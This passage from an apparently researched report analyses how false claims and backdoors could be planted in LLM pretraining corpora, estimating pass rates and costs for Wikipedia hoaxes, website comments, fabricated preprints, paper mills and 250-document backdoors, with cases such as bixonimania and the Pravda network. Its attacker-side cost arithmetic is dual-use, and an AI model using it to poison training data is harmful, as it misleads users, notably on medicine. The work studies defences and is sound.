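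These famous cases don't show how long a typical hoax survives. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) uses Wikipedia's own list of hoaxes, which includes only hoaxes that went undetected for more than a month after editors had checked the page, or that reliable media discussed. The list therefore omits most hoaxes removed on their first day. Most of the listed hoaxes date from 2005 to 2007, and the number falls from 2008 onwards. Editors may have become better at stopping hoaxes, but some newer ones may also still be undetected.

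Researchers have tried to detect hoax articles automatically. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) pairs 311 proven hoax articles with about 30,000 genuine ones on similar subjects, such as newly discovered species, so that a program can't identify hoaxes just by their odd topics. It also describes an earlier dataset with 1,300 genuine articles that editors had marked as containing false information. The attacker in the tea example would more likely add a false sentence to an established article, because that doesn't create a new page for editors to check.

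### Common Crawl has no editors to outrun

Timing matters much less for Common Crawl. In an appendix, Carlini's team considered whether a similar attack would work there but gave no formula for predicting when the crawler would visit a page. An attacker who owns a site doesn't need one, because no editor will remove the false text before the crawler returns. The attacker can also add links to new pages for the crawler to find.

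The team spent only $0.84 to find suitable sites by searching ten years of Common Crawl records for domains that appeared often. An attacker can be less sure that the crawler will return. Domains that failed to serve a working page in several successive crawls seemed to drop to a lower priority, and one of the team's purchased domains accounted for more than 90% of the crawler responses they found. But the team's server returned errors to discourage crawling, so an attacker's working site might receive more visits.

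The appendix also calculates how much data selection can increase a small addition's share of a corpus. One megabyte of text would be about 2.5 billionths of a full Common Crawl release. If the same text passed the filters used for CC-100, a multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, it would make up about 0.0012% of the English portion and 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

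## Posting comments on other people's pages, and what filters remove

An attacker who has no suitable website and wants to avoid Wikipedia's editors can post comments under other people's articles. Graf and colleagues studied this route and, unlike Carlini's team, followed the text through extraction and filtering to a finished corpus.

Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability as a product of three chances:

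P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page drawn at random from a crawl. The second is the chance that the added text remains after software reduces the page to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. The vertical bar means "given", so each chance applies only to pages that got through the stage before.

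### From comment box to corpus

The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments in the stored copies with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. They posted nothing on real sites, because a live test could have harmed the sites' users. The team then ran the altered pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3.

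| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocklisted sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%, of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

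All three filters apply to the whole page, so whether a comment is kept depends mainly on the article above it. If the article is too short or in Polish, the pipeline discards the comment along with it. The team found that 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5% passed with planted text, which was not a significant difference.

One simulated comment stated that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. Having a language model revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the public filters did not make them significantly more likely to survive filtering, probably because a comment is such a small part of the page.

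Removing duplicate documents made no difference either, since two different articles with the same comment aren't duplicates. The full Dolma 3 pipeline, described by Ettinger and colleagues, also cuts long passages that recur across pages, so it would remove most copies of a long text pasted on many pages. The simulated comments were too short for that step to catch.

Text extraction is a more promising place to stop comments. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the extractor in the simulation, lists a setting for whether comment sections count as main content. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic web pages whose makers used a different extractor and switched comments off. Doing this takes almost no effort and blocks most planted comments, but it also removes honest discussions.

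### How many comments an attacker would need

Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough for the backdoors they tested. At an inclusion probability of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages (250 / 0.0013) to plant that many.

That figure overstates the work needed, because more than 96% of those pages have no comments and the attacker can skip them. Among pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. An attacker who posted only on English pages would also avoid most of the losses at the language filter. If the other pass rates are the same for English pages, the chance of inclusion rises to nearly 10% and the number of comments needed falls to about 2,600.

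These lower figures assume that every page with comments accepts new ones, but many do not. In a separate count, Graf's team found 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. An attacker can search for these pages, but that takes extra work.

It is unclear whether the 0.13% already accounts for closed pages. The separate count covered 100 of the crawl's archive files. According to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), the crawl has 100,000 such files and 2.16 billion pages, so 100 files should hold about 2.2 million pages. On that estimate, about 17% of pages in the crawl have comments, not 3.4%, and about 4% have open forms. The 3.4% may therefore be close to the share of pages where strangers can comment. If the 3.4% instead includes closed pages in the same proportion as the separate count, the inclusion probability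 for a random page falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need more than 800,000 random pages.

An open form also doesn't guarantee that a comment will appear. The team tested automated posting only on private copies of WordPress set to allow anonymous posts. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, but real sites may block automated posts with protections that are invisible in a crawled page, and moderators may delete what gets through. A comment about a blood-pressure tablet would look out of place under most articles, so a moderator might well remove it even though the filters wouldn't.

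The simulation also began with pages that Common Crawl had already copied. A real comment is copied only if the crawler returns to the page while the comment is still online, and HALFLIFE does not account for this. In the December 2025 crawl, 783 million addresses were new, so the crawler had visited nearly two thirds of the addresses before. Return visits are therefore common, but the chance that the crawler will return to a particular page in time is unknown. The true inclusion probability must be lower than the estimate, by an unknown amount.

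Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to this method, but it is little help in judging what a single attacker with a small budget could do. To reach 0.13%, someone would have to comment on all of the roughly 73 million pages with comments in that one crawl. Also, the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents after filtering.

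Someone else would still have written most of each document. With comments of the length tested, the attacker would contribute fewer than 10,000 words across 250 documents. A comment has little room for the mechanism, patient history and list of symptoms that a full article could give the invented interaction. The same paper's training experiments mixed the planted text directly into the training data, so they don't show what a model learns from a comment surrounded by an unrelated article.

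### Why advertisements fail

Graf's team tested programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions choose while a page is loading, and found that they don't reach the training text. Advertising might otherwise be an alternative, because an attacker can pay to place text on thousands of sites without asking each owner.

Common Crawl stores each page as the server first sends it, before scripts run and advertisements load. The team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

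Some other crawlers load pages in a full browser, so the team did the same with 10,000 pages. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them showed the ad in a separate frame whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% contained text that an extractor could read, and none of it came from advertisers. Two thirds of these slots held topic suggestions that Google generates when it has no ad to show, and the rest held stray code.

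The result is convincing for this type of advertisement because the cause is technical and applies to nearly every site. It doesn't cover sponsored articles, which the team excluded because the publisher approves them. An extractor would treat a sponsored article like any other article, since it is ordinary text on the page.

### Rewriting removes nonsense but keeps most claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poisoned text from the 2024 study of persistent poisoning by Zhang, Rando and others. They planted each kind in 257 to 310 documents that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

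| Planted text | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger string for unlocking harmful answers | 6.7% |
| The harmful answers that accompanied that trigger | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is a much better defence against backdoors than against planted claims, because a paraphrase usually destroys the exact string a backdoor depends on, while a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve a claim's meaning. Rewriting can even make a claim harder to find, since nearly half of the claims that survived had lost their question-and-answer format.

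The 65.3% figure may not apply to false scientific claims. The planted claims were comparisons with invented reasons, such as Boeing being better than Airbus, which a model can't check against a clear fact. The rewriting model might soften or drop a false statement that contradicts something it learned in training, even though it was instructed only to paraphrase. It would have no basis for correcting claims about a new tablet or an obscure tea.

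### A whole article on its own page

Someone who publishes a full article on their own site controls all the text that the filters score and doesn't need anyone's permission to post. No one seems to have tested these filters on a fabricated scientific article, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Poison Fountain, which serves crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors.

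The team collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 158 text documents and found errors in 110, mostly broken logic. About 42% stated an invented fact. One news report described a baseball game involving a team that doesn't exist. The researchers then ran both the text and genuine pages through their reconstructions of the filtering pipelines for FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older open corpus.

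| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered crawl pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered crawl pages in English | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |

FineWeb's filters removed a larger share of the faulty text than of ordinary English pages because of the text's style, not its errors. Most Poison Fountain text imitates software documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and a single rule against such text accounted for 97% of the removals. The same rule removed an even larger share of genuine documentation. Of the 158 documents that people had checked, the filters kept 27, and 23 of those contained errors. That is a higher proportion than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that the filters are more likely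 to keep faulty text.

The 13% pass rate is probably too low for the tea article, which would be ordinary prose. In a sample of 50 Poison Fountain documents, 41 were written as documentation, and FineWeb's filters kept only 1.6% of text of that kind. To reach 13% overall, the filters must have kept about two thirds of the rest, most of which is in the style of news reports. The sample is small, so the true share could be well below or above two thirds, but the estimate suggests that false text in a conventional format passes at least as often as ordinary English pages do.

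An encyclopedic tone also helps a page pass quality filters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model restyle 100,000 web documents as Wikipedia articles without changing their information. Three quality classifiers scored the new versions higher on average, and between 5% and 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted. The gain is modest, and most documents stayed on the same side of the threshold. Style seems to matter more for an article than for a comment, presumably because whoever writes an article sets the style of the whole page.

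These results also improve on the earlier estimate that a unique page has around a 5% chance of entering Olmo 3's training mix once the crawler has copied it. That estimate included pages in every language, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that only 28% of their crawl sample was in English. If the crawls behind Olmo 3 had a similar share, about 55% of English pages would have passed the first filters. If a third of those then entered the mix, as before, a unique English page would have about an 18% chance. That chance would be lower if the older crawls contained more English.

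In one confirmed case, planted text from a live website also reached a released corpus. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages, filled with nonsense assembled from fragments of real prose, such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Common Crawl had copied 36 pages of one such maze in two of its 2025 crawls. The researchers searched the 443 million FineWeb documents drawn from those crawls and found one of the pages, whose timestamp matched the crawler's copy to the second. One in 36 is close to the 3% that their reconstruction of the filters had predicted, which gives some reassurance that simulated filtering is realistic.

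Results from one pipeline still can't be carried over to another. DCLM's filters kept only 1.2% of a sample from FineWeb, so even well-written pages are unlikely to pass them. The extraction software also affects which pages survive. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the same pages through three extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one extractor. The paper recommends combining the results, which increased the amount of usable text by up to 71% without harming the models. Combining them also gives every page, including a planted one, three chances to enter the training data.

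## Publishing fabricated papers

An attacker could also write up the false claim about the tea and the tablet as a scientific paper. This takes more work than publishing an ordinary web page, but a paper can enter a corpus by several routes, and other scientists may repeat its findings in their own papers.

### How papers get into a corpus

Dolma 3 takes its scientific text mainly from academic PDFs and arXiv, a repository where scientists post preprints, which are papers shared before peer review. The PDFs supply 13.6% of the tokens in the pretraining mix, and arXiv supplies 0.86%. Together they supply about 856 billion tokens, or 14.5% of the total.

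That figure only roughly measures how much science the model was trained on. Some of the PDFs aren't research papers, since the crawler also picked up documents with private information that the developers had to remove. But the ordinary web pages in the training data must include many abstracts and articles.

Ettinger and colleagues report how many PDFs remained after each step.

| Step | PDFs left |
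|---|---|
| Unique PDFs collected | 238 million |
| After text extraction and removal of spam and most non-English documents | 160 million |
| After removal of near copies | 156 million |
| After removal of documents with private information | 148 million |
| After further filters for language, tables and numbers | 108 million |
| Used in the final pretraining mix | 83.8 million |

About 35% of the collected PDFs reach the mix, compared with the earlier estimate of 18% for unique English web pages. The chance is probably higher for an English PDF, because the 238 million PDFs collected include documents in other languages. The developers don't describe checking whether a paper was reviewed or published in a journal. The crawler started from places like paper repositories, so it is more likely to find a PDF on a preprint server than on a new personal website.

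A paper also gives the attacker more space, since the average PDF in the mix has about 9,600 tokens, nearly seven times as many as the average web page. A fabricated paper could state the interaction in its abstract, describe invented patients with liver damage, propose a mechanism and repeat the finding in its discussion. The model may also be trained on the paper again later. About 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the shorter second stage of Olmo 3's training came from a high-quality subset of the PDFs, and the developers used the same collection to train the model on long documents.

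The developers repeated the arXiv papers about 2.4 times on average, which gave those papers extra weight. But their copy of arXiv dates from April 2023, while the PDF crawl continued until December 2024. A paper posted on arXiv in mid-2024 would have been too late for the arXiv copy but could still have entered through the PDF crawl.

Many preprint servers also show the full text of a paper on an ordinary web page, which Common Crawl can copy. Bibliographic databases display abstracts on their own pages. Some older corpora, including the Pile, took abstracts directly from PubMed, the main index of medical research. The Olmo developers removed duplicates from the PDFs and the web pages separately, so the same paper could remain in both.

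### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something close to this attack in 2024. She invented a condition called bixonimania, which she described as a pinkish discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. She was teaching students where language models get their information, and she knew that most developers use Common Crawl. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to follow a condition from a loose mention online to "a full-blown disease in the large language models".

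Osmanovic Thunström's team published the first of two blog posts on Medium on 16 March 2024. Two preprints followed on Preprints.org, a free server, on 26 April and 6 May. She invented a university and a lead author for the preprints because she expected models to give more weight to academic sources. Otherwise she made little effort to spread the name, and she didn't expect it to reach the models.

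The team filled the preprints with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in "fifty made-up individuals" and sorts them into skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. It thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding and credits the foundation's "work in advanced trickery". Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, the year before the team first mentioned the disease online.

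However, most of these signs are in the body of the paper. Apart from the joke in the title and the impossible skin types, the abstract reads like a normal report of a randomised trial, with p-values and a call for further research. A corpus that contained only the abstract would omit the statement that the participants were made up.

Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts a *Nature* report published on 7 April 2026. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

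A chatbot that explains a disease when someone names it does less harm than one that suggests the disease unprompted. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the first suggestions were conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

The disease then entered the peer-reviewed literature. In November 2024, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The paper described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, and neither the reviewers nor the editors caught the error. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026.

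Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April 2026 because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". By then it had been online for 23 months, long enough for many crawls to copy it.

It is unclear how the reference got into the Cureus paper. Perhaps a chatbot suggested it and nobody opened the preprint. Unchecked references are common. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of open-access medical papers that flagged thousands of references to studies that appear not to exist. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A false claim about the tea could spread the same way if a chatbot finds the planted paper, an author cites it on the chatbot's advice, and that author's paper enters the next training corpus.

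### Did the models learn it or look it up?

The bixonimania experiment shows that false medical text posted on a blog and a preprint server can reach a chatbot's users. It is much weaker evidence that the text changed what a model learned in training.

The dates make training an unlikely explanation for the first answers. The April answers can't have come from the second preprint, which wasn't online until May, and any answers before 26 April could have drawn only on the blog. A developer would have had to collect the posts, filter them, pretrain a model and release it within about six weeks. Pretraining alone took about 47 days for Olmo 3. But Microsoft had built Copilot around its Bing search engine, and Gemini and some versions of ChatGPT could also search the web, so the chatbots could have found the material without being trained on it.

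Some answers may not have depended on the planted text, because a chatbot may agree that a disease exists simply because the question assumes it does. The description "intriguing and relatively rare" would fit almost any unfamiliar disease name. Gemini's answer is more informative because it mentioned blue light, which nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests. If the question didn't mention blue light either, the detail must have come from the planted text.

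The explanation is less clear for answers given in 2025, when new models could have been trained on the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both training data and access to live information, and her experiment did not separate the two.

Thomas Germain's hot-dog test, described earlier, shows how quickly chatbots can pick up a false claim through retrieval. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), he wrote the page in 20 minutes, and chatbots were repeating its claim within a day. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

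The false ranking also disappeared quickly. When a reporter repeated the question for Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's AI Overview responded that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first produced a hypothetical ranking, then labeled the original page misleading and linked to later coverage of the test. The companies may have corrected the answers manually, but newer search results alone would explain the change.

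Retrieval also seems to depend on what else is online. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself the champion, but the chatbot she tried to fool still chose Germain. He told Scientific American that by then his claim had been repeated in several blog posts and in his BBC article, which said it was untrue. He also found a more serious case in which an AI tool based its answer about a medical product on a fake study that a company had put online.

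To show that a model learned bixonimania in training, a researcher would have to rule out that it found the term through a web search. The simplest way is to download an open model and question it on a computer with no internet connection. The questions shouldn't supply the answer, so "What causes bixonimania?" is better than "Does blue light cause bixonimania?". The researcher should also ask about several invented diseases that nobody has posted online, to measure how often the model makes up a plausible cause for an unfamiliar name.

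Comparing two versions of a model would add to the evidence. If a version whose training data ended in 2023 produced only guesses about the disease, while one whose data ended in 2025 gave the planted cause, training would be the likely explanation. Finding the preprint in the later version's training data would strengthen the case. Training two models on data that differ only in the planted documents would provide the most convincing evidence, but this is expensive for large models and feasible for small ones.

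Olmo 3 is a good candidate for the simpler tests because anyone can search its corpus and run the model offline. Its web and PDF data end in December 2024, after both preprints and the Cureus paper had appeared. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Results will be harder to interpret for models trained on data from after April 2026, because their corpora probably contain many articles explaining that the disease is a hoax.

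### False and retracted claims already in the data

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates how many documents in three open corpora support disputed medical claims. Nobody planted these claims to influence a model, and the estimates give some idea of how much competition a fabricated paper faces. The table shows selected results for the original Dolma, a predecessor of Olmo 3's corpus.

| Disputed claim | Share of relevant documents that support it | Estimated supporting documents |
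|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 |

These numbers vary greatly between corpora. The same analysis estimates that only about 700 documents in C4 support the claim about vaccines and autism.

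One more fabricated paper would hardly change the balance of what has been written on any of these subjects. The claim that bixonimania exists, however, was uncontested, because almost everything written about it before 2026 treated it as real.

Retracted papers are another source of false claims, and retraction does not remove them from a corpus. Copies of the Cureus paper collected in December 2024 don't mention its retraction, which came more than a year later. Even if a later crawl includes the retraction notice, it is one short document among many in the training data. Developers could filter out papers using retraction lists, but these only cover papers that have already been retracted.

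Models may not connect papers with their retractions. In 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small version of ChatGPT, to judge the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. They repeated each request 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and it answered positively about two thirds of the time.

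The model probably worked without web search, so this is closer to a test of training than the bixonimania answers are. It still doesn't prove that the model learned the claims from the retracted papers. News reports and other studies had often repeated them, and the model may have accepted some only because they sounded plausible. An obscure paper about a herbal tea would have much less support from other sources.

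### Screening, peer review and paper mills

Preprint servers usually check whether a submission looks like a scientific paper and leave readers to judge the findings. This check can be cursory. The second bixonimania preprint was submitted on a Saturday and was online by Monday, even though its funding section made it obvious that the paper was a joke. A single case can't show how often servers reject fabricated papers, but a serious attacker would leave out such obvious signs of fabrication.

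Journals are more demanding, but weak ones are easy to find. In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon submitted a paper with grave errors to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. He didn't test traditional journals, so the result doesn't give an acceptance rate for journals in general.

An attacker can also pay a paper mill. Mills sell manuscripts and individual places on their author lists, and they often collude with journal editors. Reese Richardson, Spencer Hong and Anna Abalkina collected the advertised prices in a dataset called BuyTheBy. Richardson (2026) describes it as the largest of its kind, with 18,710 advertisements from seven mills in seven countries.

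First authorship of a paper costs between $56 and $5,631, according to Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot*. Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* reports a median price of $788 for first place and $420 for fifth. If prices fall evenly between the two, all five places on a typical paper would cost about $3,000, which is a crude estimate of the price of a whole paper.

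These are advertised prices, and customers may pay less. The usual customer wants authorship credit for career reasons and may not care what the paper says. An attacker has no use for the credit but needs the paper to report a particular false finding. A mill might charge more to write a paper to order, or refuse a claim that could attract attention. The attacker could instead write the paper with a language model and pay only for help in getting it published.

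Paper mills can get many papers published. Investigators recently identified 1,720 problematic papers in 286 proceedings of conferences run by IEEE, a large engineering society. Such papers made up nearly a quarter of the total at the worst-affected conference.

Journals and conferences have also started experimenting with AI reviewers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2026) tested whether a language model could write unsound papers that other models would accept. The researchers had GPT-5 invent results on AI research topics, draw figures from them and write complete papers, without running any experiments. GPT-5 used tricks such as claiming extraordinary improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison, adding impressive-looking statistics and hiding a gap in a proof.

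Three older OpenAI models then reviewed each paper, and the team averaged their scores. To set a realistic pass mark, the team had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference whose outcomes are public. With the most successful approach, the reviewers accepted 18% of the fabricated papers. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. Asking them to look for fabrication helped little, and their accuracy at detecting it was barely better than chance.

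An earlier version by Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) reported a maximum acceptance rate of 82%. The 18% figure is the better guide because it comes from the peer-reviewed version. ICLR accepted about a third of its real submissions in 2025, so the 18% rate suggests that the reviewers favoured honest papers to some extent.

But an attacker can submit a paper more than once. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance, five attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a bad paper tends to be rejected everywhere, but the attacker could revise it after each rejection. The team excluded such revisions, hidden instructions aimed at the reviewing models, and human reviewers, who still decide what most journals publish. Both the writing and the reviewing models are now more than a year old, and it is unclear whether newer models would make fabricated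 papers easier or harder to publish.

Peer review may not matter much to an attacker who only wants to reach a training corpus like Olmo 3's. Journal publication mainly improves the chances that search tools will find the paper, that scientists will cite it and that it will stay online. Bixonimania got its first journal citation without being published in a journal, but an attacker trying to repeat that result couldn't count on the same luck.

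### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots, consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that its operators were writing for web crawlers.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their answers. The prompts included neutral questions, leading questions that assumed the story was true, and requests from someone trying to spread it, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get false claims when they ask about the news.

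The peer-reviewed analysis that attributed the problem to gaps in credible coverage found disinformation in only 5% of the answers from four chatbots and references to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%. In most answers that cited those sites, the chatbot warned that the claims were unverified or disputed. The two audits used different chatbots and questions, which probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

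Neither audit shows that the network changed what any model learned in training. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles, which suggests that at least those answers relied on retrieval. An English-language corpus like Olmo's would also exclude most of the 3.6 million articles, because many are in other languages and near copies count only once. Some could still get through, and researchers could count them in an open corpus. Commercial developers would have to count them in their own data, since outsiders can't search it.

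## How many false documents it takes

An attacker first has to estimate n, the number of planted documents the corpus must contain for the attack to work. The most important thing to know about n is whether it grows with the corpus. If an attack needs a fixed number of planted documents, adding honest text doesn't make it any harder, but if it needs a fixed share of the corpus, the attacker has to write more whenever a developer adds honest text.

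At current scale, an adversary would need far more false documents if the requirement is a fixed share of the training data than if it is a fixed number of documents. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, so a share of 0.001% would take 59 million tokens, or nearly 100,000 articles of 600 tokens each. The fixed number could be a few hundred.

### A fixed count for a simple backdoor

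In earlier studies of pretraining, researchers assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each model's training data.

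They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size. That made 24 combinations, and they trained each one three times to allow for chance variation.

Each planted document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. To check whether a model had learned to write nonsense after the trigger, the team had it continue 300 unpoisoned excerpts with and without the phrase, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is very high for nonsense. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

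With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it worked at none. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, which is a smaller and smaller share as the corpus grows:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
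| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack did not weaken down the table, as it should have if the share of planted documents decided the outcome. According to the charts in Anthropic's account of the study, the smallest model had the smallest rise in perplexity, about 240, while the others ended above 400. The charts also show that the backdoor appeared suddenly, once a model had seen between 100 and 250 planted documents, which explains why 100 documents failed completely instead of producing a weaker effect.

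The team then tested whether the arrangement of the planted text mattered, using a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. A model learns from one batch of texts at a time and adjusts its parameters after each. The team varied how much of a batch they poisoned, from 10% to 50%, and whether they poisoned every batch, every second one or every fifth.

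Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more examples when they were packed densely into batches, possibly because the model was then updated on them fewer times. An attacker on the open web wouldn't face this problem, since a few hundred documents spread over trillions of tokens would seldom share a batch.

Pythia learned the backdoor about equally fast at different stages of training. The team gave the same poisoned batches to copies of the model taken from about a quarter of the way through training, from the middle and from the very end, and all three learned the backdoor after about four batches. But further training on clean text slowly weakened it, so the effect of planted text that appears late in training has less time to fade.

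The constant count may not hold for a current model, for two reasons. First, the largest corpus in the study had 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's has about 23 times as many. Second, model size rose with corpus size in most of the comparisons, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. The runs that changed only the amount of text showed no dilution effect, but they covered only a fourfold range. These tests used at most 40 tokens per parameter, while Olmo 3 trained on well over 100.

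### False medical articles in The Pile

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment with false medical text. The researchers replaced part of the Pile with fabricated articles, setting each dose as a share of the training data rather than a number of documents, and trained models on the result. They used no trigger, so their experiment is much closer to planting a false claim than the 250-document study is.

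*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* uses 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In each field, GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 false articles on each of ten topics, and the other ten served as controls. The articles averaged 600 tokens, according to the paper's supplement. The first models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the false articles. TechSpot reports that these models produced more harmful text about both the attacked topics and medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

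At those doses, 0.5% to 1% of the training text, false articles may have been about as common as honest documents on the same topics. All 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents, so ten topics would account for 0.75% on average. The comparison is rough because some topics are much more common than others, and a document that mentions a stroke may not be about strokes.

The team then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. They put false articles about vaccines into the training data of 4-billion-parameter models, which were trained on about 105 billion tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the team as reporting that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens produced a 4.8% increase in harmful content. That took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

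To measure harm, the team had the models complete short openings, such as a vaccine's name followed by "safety" or "may cause". Clinical reviewers then judged the passages without knowing which model had produced them.

The 4.8% rise is probably in percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the answers were harmful at this dose, and a relative rise of 4.8% on such a low rate would be far too small to detect in the hundreds of passages that people reviewed. If so, the clean model gave harmful answers 2% to 3% of the time, and poisoning added about one harmful answer in every 20.

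The evidence for the lowest dose, 0.001%, is thin. In a summary for clinicians, Carew gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. The result is believable because larger doses also did damage, but 0.001% is not an established threshold.

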